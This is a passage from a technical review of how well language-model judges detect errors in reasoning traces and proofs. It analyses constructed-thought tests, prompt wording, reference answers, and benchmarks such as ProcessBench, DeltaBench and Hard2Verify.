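All the judges got more than 70% of the questions right when they solved them from scratch, but they detected a substantially smaller share of the incorrect thoughts. Yang and colleagues conclude that assessing existing reasoning is harder for these models than producing their own.

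The gap is surprising because a judge that can solve a question can reject every incorrect thought on it by comparing the thought with its own answer. With this method, its detection rate should be at least as high as its solving accuracy. The prompt ruled this method out, so a low detection rate doesn't show that the judge lacked the knowledge to catch the error.

The comparison of solving accuracy with the detection rate also covers only half of the judge's task, because it leaves out the acceptance rate, which was much higher.

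### The control with correct thoughts

For the control, the researchers collected traces of R1-Distill models answering 1,995 questions correctly. They reused the prompt for incorrect thoughts, but the right verdict was now "yes". The judges accepted correct thoughts much more reliably than they had rejected incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judges may tend to rate any thought about the given question as helpful.

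Some of the difference could come from the difficulty of the questions. The control includes 97% of MATH-500, while the incorrect thoughts cover only the 29% on which the small model made at least one mistake. A judge may well find reasoning easier to follow on easier questions. This can be checked, because the researchers have published their data and, based on the totals for each test, at least 1,171 questions must have both a correct and an incorrect thought. Comparing only those questions would remove the difference in difficulty, but the correct thoughts would still come from five models and the incorrect ones from only the smallest.

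A bias toward answering "yes" is an unlikely explanation, because the same judges answered "no" to nearly all of the irrelevant thoughts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found a bias toward "no" instead. Braun asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the same questions about legal texts in several wordings. When an English question was changed from a choice between two named options to a yes-or-no question, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. The models answered in one word without reasoning, so the result may not apply to judges that write out their reasoning first.

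A simpler explanation is that a judge answers "yes" to any thought about the right question unless it finds an error. Such a judge would accept most correct thoughts and many incorrect ones, even with no bias toward "yes" or "no". Under either explanation, a "yes" is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

Other tests have found the same imbalance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on automatic checking, cites a language model that rejected 66.4% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and accepted 83.8% of right ones. *CLUE* (2025) reports a more severe case, in which a model judge rejected only 34.4% of Polaris-4B's wrong solutions to the 2025 AIME.

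But judges can also reject correct responses. *Checking the Checkers* reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong responses in that test were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes that models make on their own.

### When the prompt names the fault

The detection rates for the other three kinds have no such control. Nobody gave the judges a good thought and asked whether it was rambling or had solved a different question. A judge that always answered "no" would have scored 100% on all three. The R1-Distill judges probably weren't doing that, since they answered "yes" often enough under the prompt for incorrect thoughts. But that was a different prompt, and asking about one particular fault can make a judge report it where it doesn't exist.

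Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect directly in *Critical or Compliant?*. They took sound explanations of moral judgements about pictures and removed an important premise or step from some of them. They then tried a generic prompt about errors, a prompt that listed the types of fault, and a prompt specifically about omissions.

| Prompt | Omissions detected | Sound explanations flagged | Balanced accuracy |
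|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 55.5% |
| List of fault types | 79% | 20% | 79.5% |
| Omissions only | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The prompt about omissions flagged half of the sound explanations. It looks like the best of the three prompts if scored on faulty explanations alone, which is how Yang and colleagues scored three of their four kinds of constructed thoughts. The prompt that listed fault types was better because it raised the detection rate without adding false alarms. Park and colleagues found that the wording mattered much less for contradictions and invented details.

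The R1-Distill judges might not have raised as many false alarms. The prompt for irrelevant and misdirected thoughts gave the judge a choice between the given question and a different one, which is more even-handed than asking about a single fault. An irrelevant thought is also much easier to confirm than an omission. Still, unless the judge also sees good thoughts under the same prompt, a high detection rate can't show how well it tells good thoughts from bad ones.

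Results on uninformative thoughts may depend the most on the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges often approved a single symbol or a generic phrase used to open a piece of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of such inputs and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These inputs resemble the 15 handwritten rambles, which were the easiest kind for the R1-Distill judges to reject. The two tests used different models, and o1, the only reasoning model of the four, did best. But the prompt probably matters too, because the R1-Distill judges had to decide specifically whether the text was rambling.

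A developer who doesn't know which fault to expect could put all three questions to the judge and reject a thought if any answer is "no", but this would increase false alarms. If the judge wrongly answered "no" to each question for 5% of good thoughts, independently of the other questions, the developer would reject 14% of good thoughts. At 10% per question, the developer would reject 27%.

### Whole thoughts from one family of models

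Each verdict in this test covers a whole thought, so the results are hard to apply to single steps. A judge gets the same credit for rejecting an incorrect thought whether it finds the real error or misreads a sound step. A correct thought may also contain redundant or false steps, because the researchers selected it only by its final answer.

Models may judge reasoning better step by step for some purposes. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025), human experts marked individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems for relevance to the question and coherence with the previous steps. Several models then judged the same steps, and they agreed with the experts significantly better when they used the paper's step-level method than when they assessed whole traces. This fits the weaker results for full-length thoughts in Yang and colleagues' test, although the step-level study measures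 relevance and coherence, not whether a thought reaches the right answer.

All 1,240 incorrect thoughts come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, run at a setting that encourages mistakes. Many of its errors are probably cruder than a strong model's, which would make them easier to catch. Of the 1,240 thoughts, 967 (78%) concern science questions with four options. The error in these may be a wrong fact rather than a wrong inference, so a judge that lacks that fact can check every step and still miss the error.

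The test may have been harder because all the judges and the writer are distilled from the same large model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models of their own family, and that this tendency grows with the similarity between the writer's solutions and the judge's. A judge from another company might therefore have caught more of these errors. The crudeness of the errors would have made the test easier, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

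Despite these limits, constructed thoughts have clear advantages over traces collected from ordinary use. Ordinary traces contain few irrelevant thoughts, so a test built on them would provide little evidence of how judges handle such thoughts. Constructing the thoughts also lets researchers change the fault while keeping the question fixed. For each of 1,240 questions, the same judge evaluated a ramble, an unrelated trace, a near miss and a wrong solution. If the comparison uses the same 1,240 questions for every kind, the questions alone can't explain why the judge detected wrong solutions much less often.

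### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on models released in 2026. The original paper used only the R1-Distill models as judges, although its experiments on recovering from a bad start included two other model families. *Measuring Off-Trajectory Math Reasoning of LLMs* covers 15 open models, but it too is about recovery.

Among the more recent work, the study of moral explanations comes closest. Park and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models on explanations with three kinds of constructed fault. GPT-4V wrote the original explanations, GPT-5.2 and human annotators checked them, and the researchers then edited in the faults. Individual models detected 70 to 94% of the contradictions, 50 to 88% of the invented details and 30 to 68% of the omissions. People also missed omissions most often. They flagged 39.4% of the explanations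 with an omission, compared with 69.0% of those with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 15.5% of the sound ones.

In this study, a judge that missed a fault had to report that there was no error, so a preference for "yes" can't explain the misses. This supports the view that judges accept reasoning when they find no fault in it.

Park and colleagues also ran the judge five times on each of 50 explanations per condition. It identified the contradictions in every run and the invented details in 95.6% of runs, but the omissions in only 28.4%. If every omission had the same 28.4% chance of detection in each run, the judge would have detected about 81% of them at least once in five runs, but it detected only 42.0%. It missed more than half of the omissions every time, so rerunning a judge is a poor way to find faults it has missed.

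Newer models may not lean towards acceptance on every task. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 recent models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has done its job. All 19 were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. Their programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid cases and accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. Most of the valid cases that the programs didn't accept received an explicit "fail" rather than no decision.

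A checking program can reject valid work because it expects one particular result and the agent has reached another acceptable one, while a judge reading a trace can miss an error and let the trace pass. This is a reason to measure the rates of false rejection and false acceptance again for each task, even with a judge that has done well on other tasks.

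## Telling the judge not to solve the problem

In every prompt, Yang and colleagues told the judges of constructed thoughts to assess a solution without solving the problem themselves. The smallest judge often broke this rule, so its scores depend on how well it follows instructions as well as on how well it judges. Other researchers advise instead having the judge solve the problem first or giving it the answer.

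### Why forbid solving

The simplest reason to tell the judge not to solve the problem is that its task is classification. The judge is prompted to answer "yes" or "no", so an answer like "x = 4" does not give a verdict.

Solving a problem also takes more tokens than checking a solution, and a judge that solves the problem first has to do both. *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B used an average of 7,792 tokens to solve a problem from OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems. When Khalifa and colleagues had the same model judge solutions to problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, its accurate checks typically took fewer than 3,000 tokens.

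A less obvious risk is that the judge re-solves the problem and checks only whether the candidate's final answer matches its own, without reading the steps. It can then reject a wrong solution without locating the mistake, and it can miss a false step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

A judge that checks only the final answer can score well without assessing the reasoning. In a physics study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Flagging only the solutions with wrong final answers catches 83 of the 107 faulty ones (77.6%) and accepts all the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of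 88.8%.

A model that solved every question correctly but never read the reasoning would get the same score, even though it would miss all 24 hidden errors and could not locate any mistakes. Without access to the answer, none of the eight judges in the study scored as high. The best, Fable 5, reached 84.4%.

### The instruction and the forced opening

Yang and colleagues end every judging prompt with the sentence "Make sure not to solve the given question yourself." In early trials, the models tended to use their reasoning to solve the question anyway. The researchers then started the models' reasoning with "Okay, so I need to figure out whether the thinking process provided" and let the models continue from there. They took these words from runs in which the models had done the task as instructed.

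The opening works differently from the instruction. A language model continues the text it has so far, and after half a sentence about whether the thinking process does something, the most likely continuation is an assessment. But the opening influences only the start of the response, and the model can still start solving the problem after it finishes that sentence.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) uses a similar technique. Its template for reasoning models tells the judge to act as a mathematics teacher, check each step in order and verify all calculations. It also supplies the first sentence of the judge's reply, which is about verifying the solution step by step. Khalifa and colleagues instead add text at the end. They let their trained judge write up to 8,192 tokens, then append the question "Is the solution correct?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This produces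 a score even if the judge never finished its check, though such a score may not be worth much.

Developers can force the opening of a model's reasoning only if they control that reasoning, as they do with open models. Yang and colleagues could not insert text into the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because customers can use those models only through an interface that hides the reasoning. Someone using a closed model this way can only instruct it not to solve the problem.

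The instruction is also vague about what counts as solving. Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the thought's answer is oxygen. To reject it, the judge must recall that the gas is carbon dioxide, which amounts to solving the problem. Many of the test's incorrect thoughts may be like this, since most of them concern science questions. The judge can identify irrelevant and misdirected thoughts without solving the problem, by comparing them with the question.

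### The errors of the 7B judge

The 7B judge often solved the question even with the forced opening. Yang and colleagues report what share of its errors came from solving instead of judging. They list six percentages but name only five kinds of thought. The missing kind is probably the first 10% of a misdirected thought, which was included in the test and would fit in fourth place. The table assigns the figures on that assumption.

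| Kind of thought | Share of errors that came from solving |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | 24% |
| Irrelevant, first 10% | 40% |
| Irrelevant, full | 89% |
| Misdirected, first 10% (presumed) | 38% |
| Misdirected, full | 43% |
| Incorrect | 62% |

These are shares of the errors, not of all verdicts. As an invented example, suppose the judge got 30 of 100 full irrelevant thoughts wrong and 60 of 100 incorrect ones. Solving would account for about 27 of the 30 errors and 37 of the 60. Without those runs, the judge's error rate would fall from 30% to 4% (3 of 73) on irrelevant thoughts and from 60% to 37% (23 of 63) on incorrect ones.

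So a low score on full irrelevant thoughts is poor evidence that a small model can't recognize a change of subject, because in most of its errors the model never compared the two subjects. But about three quarters of the errors on uninformative thoughts had another cause, so the judge may have mistaken some of the rambling for information.

Larger judges scored higher, but some of that gain may come from following the instruction more reliably. The paper doesn't break down the results for the 8B to 70B judges in the same way, so readers can't tell how much.

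Another gap is that the analysis covers only errors. The judge may also have solved the question in many runs where its verdict was right. This is especially likely for incorrect thoughts, since comparing answers is a good way to arrive at "no". If the judge solved the question in 62% of its successful runs too, solving would not explain the errors.

If the judge solves the problem instead of judging the step, its output may contain a number where the verdict should be. A program can detect this and run the judge again, so the error can be easier for a developer to handle than a mistaken "yes".

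### Judges that give no usable verdict

Models sometimes try to solve the problem when the prompt asks them to judge a solution and doesn't tell them not to solve it. Khalifa and colleagues asked four reasoning models to review and critique a solution step by step and then answer yes or no. Many outputs contained no verdict that a program could extract. In some, the model had tried to solve the problem from scratch, which the researchers think is a habit from its training. In others, it ran out of tokens or repeated itself endlessly.

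One of their examples shows how solving can spoil a sound judgement. The problem asks for the value of

x = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …))))

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B found a false equation in step 6 and correctly concluded that the solution was flawed from there on. It could have stopped there, but it calculated the fraction numerically as a check and got about 2.414, while its own algebra gave √2, or about 1.414.

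The two numbers belong to different fractions. The pattern repeats every two levels, so x = 1 + 1/y, where y = 1 + 2/x is the fraction that starts one level down. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x² = 2, so x = √2 and y = 1 + √2, which is about 2.414. The model had apparently calculated y instead of x. It then kept trying to reconcile the two values, although the error it had found in step 6 did not depend on either.

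This model's inaccurate checks were often 7,000 to 8,000 tokens long. Writing more would not necessarily have helped. When Khalifa and colleagues made judges keep rechecking their work on 200 Omni-MATH problems, the untrained judge's score fell once it had written more than 16,000 tokens.

To fix this, they trained each of the four models on example checks and called the result ThinkPRM. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of solutions from PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels. They kept 1,000 that followed the required format, agreed with the human label on every step judged, and stayed within 4,096 tokens. These averaged 1,037 tokens.

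In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the OlympiadBench problems in ProcessBench and the second is for the Omni-MATH problems. Random guessing would give F1 scores of 39.1 and 32.7, respectively.

| Model | F1 before training | No usable verdict before | F1 after training | No usable verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 / 5.4 | 51.4% / 55.1% | 76.3 / 75.7 | 1.4% / 2.4% |
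| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 / 45.7 | 18.2% / 20.9% | 73.4 / 74.0 | 1.1% / 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 / 67.8 | 13.3% / 18.6% | 87.3 / 85.7 | 2.3% / 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 / 55.5 | 7.9% / 10.9% | 73.1 / 73.2 | 15.1% / 7.9% |

Training almost eliminated unusable outputs in the three R1-Distill models, but QwQ-32B-Preview's share of unusable outputs nearly doubled on OlympiadBench problems. Its change on Omni-MATH problems is unclear because two tables in the paper give different shares before training, 10.9% and 3.2%. Khalifa and colleagues had updated only a small set of added weights in this model, and they expect full training to fix this.

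But missing verdicts can't explain all of the low scores. If unusable outputs counted as misses and were spread evenly, and every usable verdict were right, the 1.5B model would have an F1 of about 65 on OlympiadBench problems and QwQ-32B-Preview would have 96. They actually scored 5.0 and 50.6, so many of their usable verdicts must have been wrong. QwQ-32B-Preview also gained more than 20 points on these problems after training, even though it produced more unusable outputs. Training must have improved the judging as well as the format.

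Still, the 1.5B model improved strikingly, ending up slightly ahead of the 7B model and QwQ-32B-Preview. A thousand examples are unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics, so much of its initial failure was probably due to not knowing how to carry out the task. This is a reason to be cautious about small models' scores in tests that use prompts alone, including the 7B judge's scores on constructed thoughts.

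Khalifa and colleagues may have discouraged re-solving by how they chose their training examples. They also tried a looser filter, which kept any check whose final verdict matched the correctness of the solution's answer. It kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 under the strict filter, but a 1.5B model trained on them was a substantially worse judge. A check that only compares answers can pass the looser filter, whereas passing the strict one requires judging the individual steps correctly, which usually means reading them.

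Rewording a few words of the instruction also changed F1, by as much as 3 to 4 points in some cases, and changing the required output changed it much more. On Omni-MATH problems, QwQ-32B-Preview had an F1 of 36.6 when it had to label every step, 55.5 when it gave one verdict on the whole solution, and 69.0 when it first had to find the earliest wrong step. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 71.4, 67.8 and 76.6 under the same three prompts.

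Asking for the earliest wrong step gave the best F1 for both models, possibly in part because a judge can't locate an error by comparing final answers and has to read the steps closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because asking for a label on every step also requires close reading, and it made QwQ-32B-Preview worse.

### Asking for particular checks

A prompt can also tell the judge what to do instead of solving, as one of the baseline prompts in *AgentV-RL* (2026) does. It tells the judge to inspect the solution step by step and adds, "do not re-solve unless a single local derivation is trivially needed". The judge is told to check whether the algebraic steps are legal, proposed roots satisfy the equation, the solution covers special cases, the conditions of each theorem hold, and the conclusion agrees with the steps before it. If the reasoning is wrong or incomplete, the judge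 must not write its own full solution.

This is clearer than a general ban because it separates a local calculation from a new solution. Suppose a solution claims that 2 is the largest root of x³ − 4x² + x + 6 = 0. The judge can substitute 2 and get 8 − 16 + 2 + 6 = 0, which confirms that 2 is a root without solving the equation. But the substitution doesn't show whether 2 is the largest root, and the largest is actually 3. The judge also has to check the step that rules out larger roots, or identify that the step is missing.

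The same prompt tells the judge to use an "Expected Answer" to find errors, but later describes the task as starting with only a problem and a solution. If the judge receives the expected answer, it has little reason to solve the problem, but it can again compare the solution's last line with that answer instead of reading the steps.

The prompt in *OPV* (2025) tells the judge not to call an answer wrong just because its solution differs from the judge's own. It also tells the judge to repeat each step before checking it, to avoid missing details, and to try to construct a counterexample to any step that looks doubtful.

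A judge can use a counterexample to show that a step is false without solving the problem. If a step claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, the judge can try n = 40 and get 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This method works only for general claims, so it doesn't help with a wrong fact or a misread question.

### Giving the judge an answer

The opposite approach, having the judge solve the problem first, is older. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants with a language model as the judge. They noticed that the judge could make mistakes in grading mathematics questions it was able to solve, because the candidate answers misled it. In their reference-guided method, the judge first answered the question without seeing the candidate answers, then graded them with its own answer as a reference. This reduced its errors on mathematics.

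Settling on an answer before reading any reasoning protects the judge from reasoning that is persuasive but wrong. However, the judge has to produce a full solution to each problem, and a mistake in that solution can lead it to reject correct work. A correct reference answer from a trusted source avoids both drawbacks.

Yeadon and colleagues tested how a reference answer affects a judge of reasoning. Their judges had to report whether a physics solution contained an error and, if so, name the first false step. They did this without the answer, with the answer labelled as unverified, and with the answer labelled as known to be correct. The prompt that labelled the answer as correct also warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

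Average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% without the answer to 71.2% with the unverified one and 79.6% with the certified one. About a third of the gain from the certified answer came from fewer false flags, as the judges accepted 75.7% of the sound solutions instead of 65.5%. The rest came from detecting more errors, but only in solutions with a wrong final answer, where the detection rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that had an error but a correct final answer, it fell by 8.3 points. With so few solutions, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, but there is no sign of a substantial benefit.

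The judges also became better at detecting errors than at locating them. Averaged over the eight judges, the share of faulty solutions in which the judge identified the exact first false step rose from 26.1% to 37.9%. The judges flagged steps after the true error more often than steps before it. They may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion, but the experiment can't confirm this.

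To find out how far the judges relied on the answer they were given, Yeadon and colleagues told seven of them that the wrong final answers in 82 solutions were known to be correct. The judges flagged these solutions 65.9 points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge working without the answer had named exactly the right step. Judges accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

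Conversely, when the researchers attached a false answer to sound solutions, the flag rate rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the judges blamed a step in the working rather than the conclusion, although the working contained no errors according to the study's labels.

Stronger judges were no less vulnerable to false reference answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong solutions when it was given no reference answer, but only 26.8% when it was given a false one that matched the solution. For Fable 5, the figures were 83.3% and 19.2%. It is reasonable for a judge to believe the reference answer, since the prompt describes it as known to be correct. But reference answers are sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically unsound.

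A possible compromise is to have the judge read the solution first and see the answer afterwards. The researchers showed each judge its earlier verdict and the certified answer, and let it revise. After this step, the judges named the exact first false step in 41.8% of faulty solutions, the best result of any condition.

Showing the answer second may also have preserved more of the judges' own findings. Averaging the study's figures for each type of hidden error gives a detection rate of about 52% without the answer, 44% with the certified answer from the start, and 49% when the answer came second. With only 24 solutions containing hidden errors, these differences are too small to be reliable. The judges also withdrew some correct flags once they saw that the final answer was right. Compared with a control in which they reconsidered without the answer, their withdrawal rate was 18.9 percentage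 points higher for flags on hidden errors and 41.4 points higher for flags on sound solutions, where withdrawing was correct.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given the same judges the same thoughts with and without the instruction not to solve, so its effect is unmeasured. Yang and colleagues report that models tended to ignore the instruction before the team added the forced opening, but they don't report how often, or how accurate the judges were with or without the opening. Khalifa and colleagues changed the behaviour by training, and Yeadon and colleagues changed the information available to the judge.

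Telling a capable judge not to solve the problem should make little difference when a thought is irrelevant, since the judge can recognize that without solving anything. A small judge might do better on these thoughts with the instruction because it would return a verdict more often. The instruction could lower the detection rate for incorrect thoughts, because solving the problem is often an effective way to detect them.

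A fair test would compare at least four prompts: one that doesn't mention solving, one that forbids it, one that forbids it and also forces the opening, and one that has the judge solve first. Each would need several wordings, since a few words can move F1 by 3 or 4 points. The test would also need correct thoughts, to show whether a higher detection rate comes with a lower acceptance rate, and a count of how often the judge solved the problem in both successful and failed runs. The data from the test of constructed thoughts would be a good start, since many of its questions have both a correct and an incorrect thought.

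## Finding faults in human-marked and altered solutions

Most tests of judges use either ordinary model solutions in which people have marked the faults, or sound solutions to which researchers have added a fault. The marked solutions contain mistakes that models actually make, but the people marking them can miss some and disagree about others. Researchers know which fault they added to a sound solution, though it may not resemble a natural one. In both kinds of test, as in the test with constructed thoughts, many judges accept most of the sound work and miss much of the faulty work.

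### Long traces marked by section

For DeltaBench, released in February 2025, He and colleagues collected 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 concern mathematics, 373 programming, 154 natural science and 147 general reasoning. Graduates in these subjects tagged whether each section starts a new strategy, whether it is useful, whether it contains an error, and whether it reflects on earlier work and does so correctly. Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and cost about $15.

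In the study by He and colleagues, annotators found that on average 27% of the reasoning in a trace was not useful. They also found 67.8% of the reflections useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer. Jiang and colleagues reported about half that share for problems with pictures. One reason for the difference may be that He and colleagues used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors, so their figures describe reasoning that had mostly gone wrong.

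The paper's label for the 27%, "redundant", is probably too narrow. The annotators counted a section as useful if it could help lead to the right answer, so a section with a serious mistake can count as not useful even if it repeats nothing. The figure therefore seems to include dead ends and errors as well as repetition.

The judges had to list every section that contained an error. GPT-4-turbo did best, with an average detection rate of 57.2%, a precision of 37.4% and an F1 of 40.8. Reasoning models had no advantage. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 28.4, o1-preview 27.0 and o1-mini 19.9, all below the small GPT-4o-mini's 37.8.

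Part of the explanation is that some judges didn't do the task. The R1-Distill models, the family Yang and colleagues used for all their judges, often answered the problem instead of assessing the trace. The 32B version had an F1 of only 16.3. Other judges, including o1-preview, tended to treat the trace as correct without examining it closely.

Prompted judges also did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. Most models were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a badly chosen strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. This gap would make sense if judges mainly check one line at a time, since that would catch a wrong calculation more easily than a strategy that doesn't suit the whole problem.

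### Solutions marked up to the first error

ProcessBench, from December 2024, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Zheng and colleagues had three experts look for the first wrong step in each solution. If the three disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth expert joined them. The researchers discarded a solution if no three experts gave the same answer, and in all they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

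The experts agreed more easily that a solution was sound than on where one went wrong. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. Another 26.6% of the flawed ones needed all five experts. The discarded solutions were probably harder to judge, so scores on ProcessBench may overstate how well a judge would do on the full set of solutions.

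One of the marked solutions looks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get 28° instead of 152°. QwQ-32B-Preview found the mistake by trying θ = 30° in the rule. Since cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2, the judge could reject the step without finding n.

When the test appeared, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest Balanced F1, at 87.9. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. Nearly every judge did worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. GPT-4o's score, for instance, fell from 79.2 on the easiest collection to 53.5 on the hardest.

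### Proofs with every step marked

By October 2025 these solutions no longer resembled the work of leading models. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended response, so a judge can't succeed by comparing final answers. The researchers employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. After the first marking, each solution went through three rounds of review. Marking took 90 minutes on average, and the annotators could consult official solutions and use software, including language models.

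Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it leaves out a case, applies a theorem whose conditions don't hold, or relies on an earlier mistake. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the first error is in step 4, and every later step depends on it. Hard2Verify counts seven wrong steps, while ProcessBench records only step 4. A judge that catches the error in step 4 and follows its consequences gets credit for all seven steps, while a judge that misses it may get credit for none. The 780 wrong steps in Hard2Verify are therefore far from independent tests.

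GPT-5 was the best judge, detecting 78.7% of the wrong steps and accepting 94.4% of the sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected almost as many wrong steps (78.6%) but accepted fewer sound ones (88.2%). Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% of the sound steps but detected only 43.7% of the wrong ones.

Even GPT-5 was much better at recognizing a flawed solution than at finding where it went wrong. It flagged at least one step in 93.7% of the flawed solutions, but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 62.7% when the prompt asked for it. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar gap on physics problems. The rates for whole solutions are based on small numbers, since the published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were free of errors.

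Some of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere, which is like concluding that x² and x are the same because they agree at x = 1. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment. It also accepted a proof by cases that left one case out.

### Scores by model size

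The three tests show different benefits from larger models. The table shows ordinary F1 for DeltaBench, Balanced F1 for ProcessBench, and the detection and acceptance rates for single steps in Hard2Verify. A dash means the published results don't include the model.

| Judge | DeltaBench | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify, detection | Hard2Verify, acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9 | 5.1 | – | – |
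| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.7 | 52.7 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 | 32.6 | 13.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.7 | 52.2 | 32.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.7 | 49.3 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | – | 61.2 | 15.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 37.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 36.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 36.0% | 91.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | – | – | 57.3% | 93.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | – | 61.7% | 94.5% |

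On ProcessBench, larger models usually did much better than smaller ones from the same family. On Hard2Verify, Qwen2.5-72B caught fewer than half as many wrong steps as the 14B model because it accepted nearly every step. The three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, hardly differed. A plausible explanation is that the ProcessBench errors are hard enough for smaller models to miss but easy enough for larger ones to catch, while none of these Qwen models could reliably follow the Hard2Verify proofs.

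In at least one comparison, reasoning effort mattered more than model size. On single steps, gpt-oss-120B had a Balanced F1 of 61.5 with reasoning effort set to low and 74.6 with it set to high. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 70.9 on high, well above the larger model on low. Running the small model up to 16 times on low and taking a majority vote did not meaningfully improve its score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge has to work through the steps in order, so one high-effort attempt is better than many low-effort ones.

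### Results from 2026

Newer judges have improved on these scores, but their published results use different tests and methods. On Hard2Verify, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, caught about 90% when it was run eight times and a step was counted as wrong if any run flagged it.

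Pooling the runs this way can only add flags, so it also produces more false ones. If a judge wrongly flags a sound step 5% of the time and its runs are independent, at least one of eight runs will flag that step 34% of the time. Real runs are not independent, so the increase is smaller, but the extra runs also find fewer new errors than independent runs would.

Barkallah and colleagues reduced the false flags by first having a model rewrite each proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The judge checks each module separately, assuming that any results cited from other modules are correct. In another call, the model then collects the objections and decides which are serious. With eight runs, this method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof than direct judging and found a similar share of the wrong ones.

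One olympiad solution proves early on that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements are far apart in the full proof, but the rewritten version puts them together so that the judge can compare them.

Errors in research mathematics are harder to find. The same researchers collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed. Eight pooled runs of GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of these errors with either method. The judge also raised many other objections, some of which may have been correct, since the papers' authors may not have found every mistake.

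A smaller test used 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, on which expert referees had agreed and in which they had identified 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors by reading the proofs directly and 66% by reading the modules, with a precision of about 76% in both cases. It had to give the right reason for each error as well as its location, which makes the result more convincing. But the two methods differ by about three errors, and GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched those of the referees. More runs hardly helped the direct method, so it mostly missed the same errors every time.

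ProcessBench has become a weak guide to performance on hard proofs. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared trained reward models on ProcessBench and found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall. The 72B version has a Balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

### How strict a judge is

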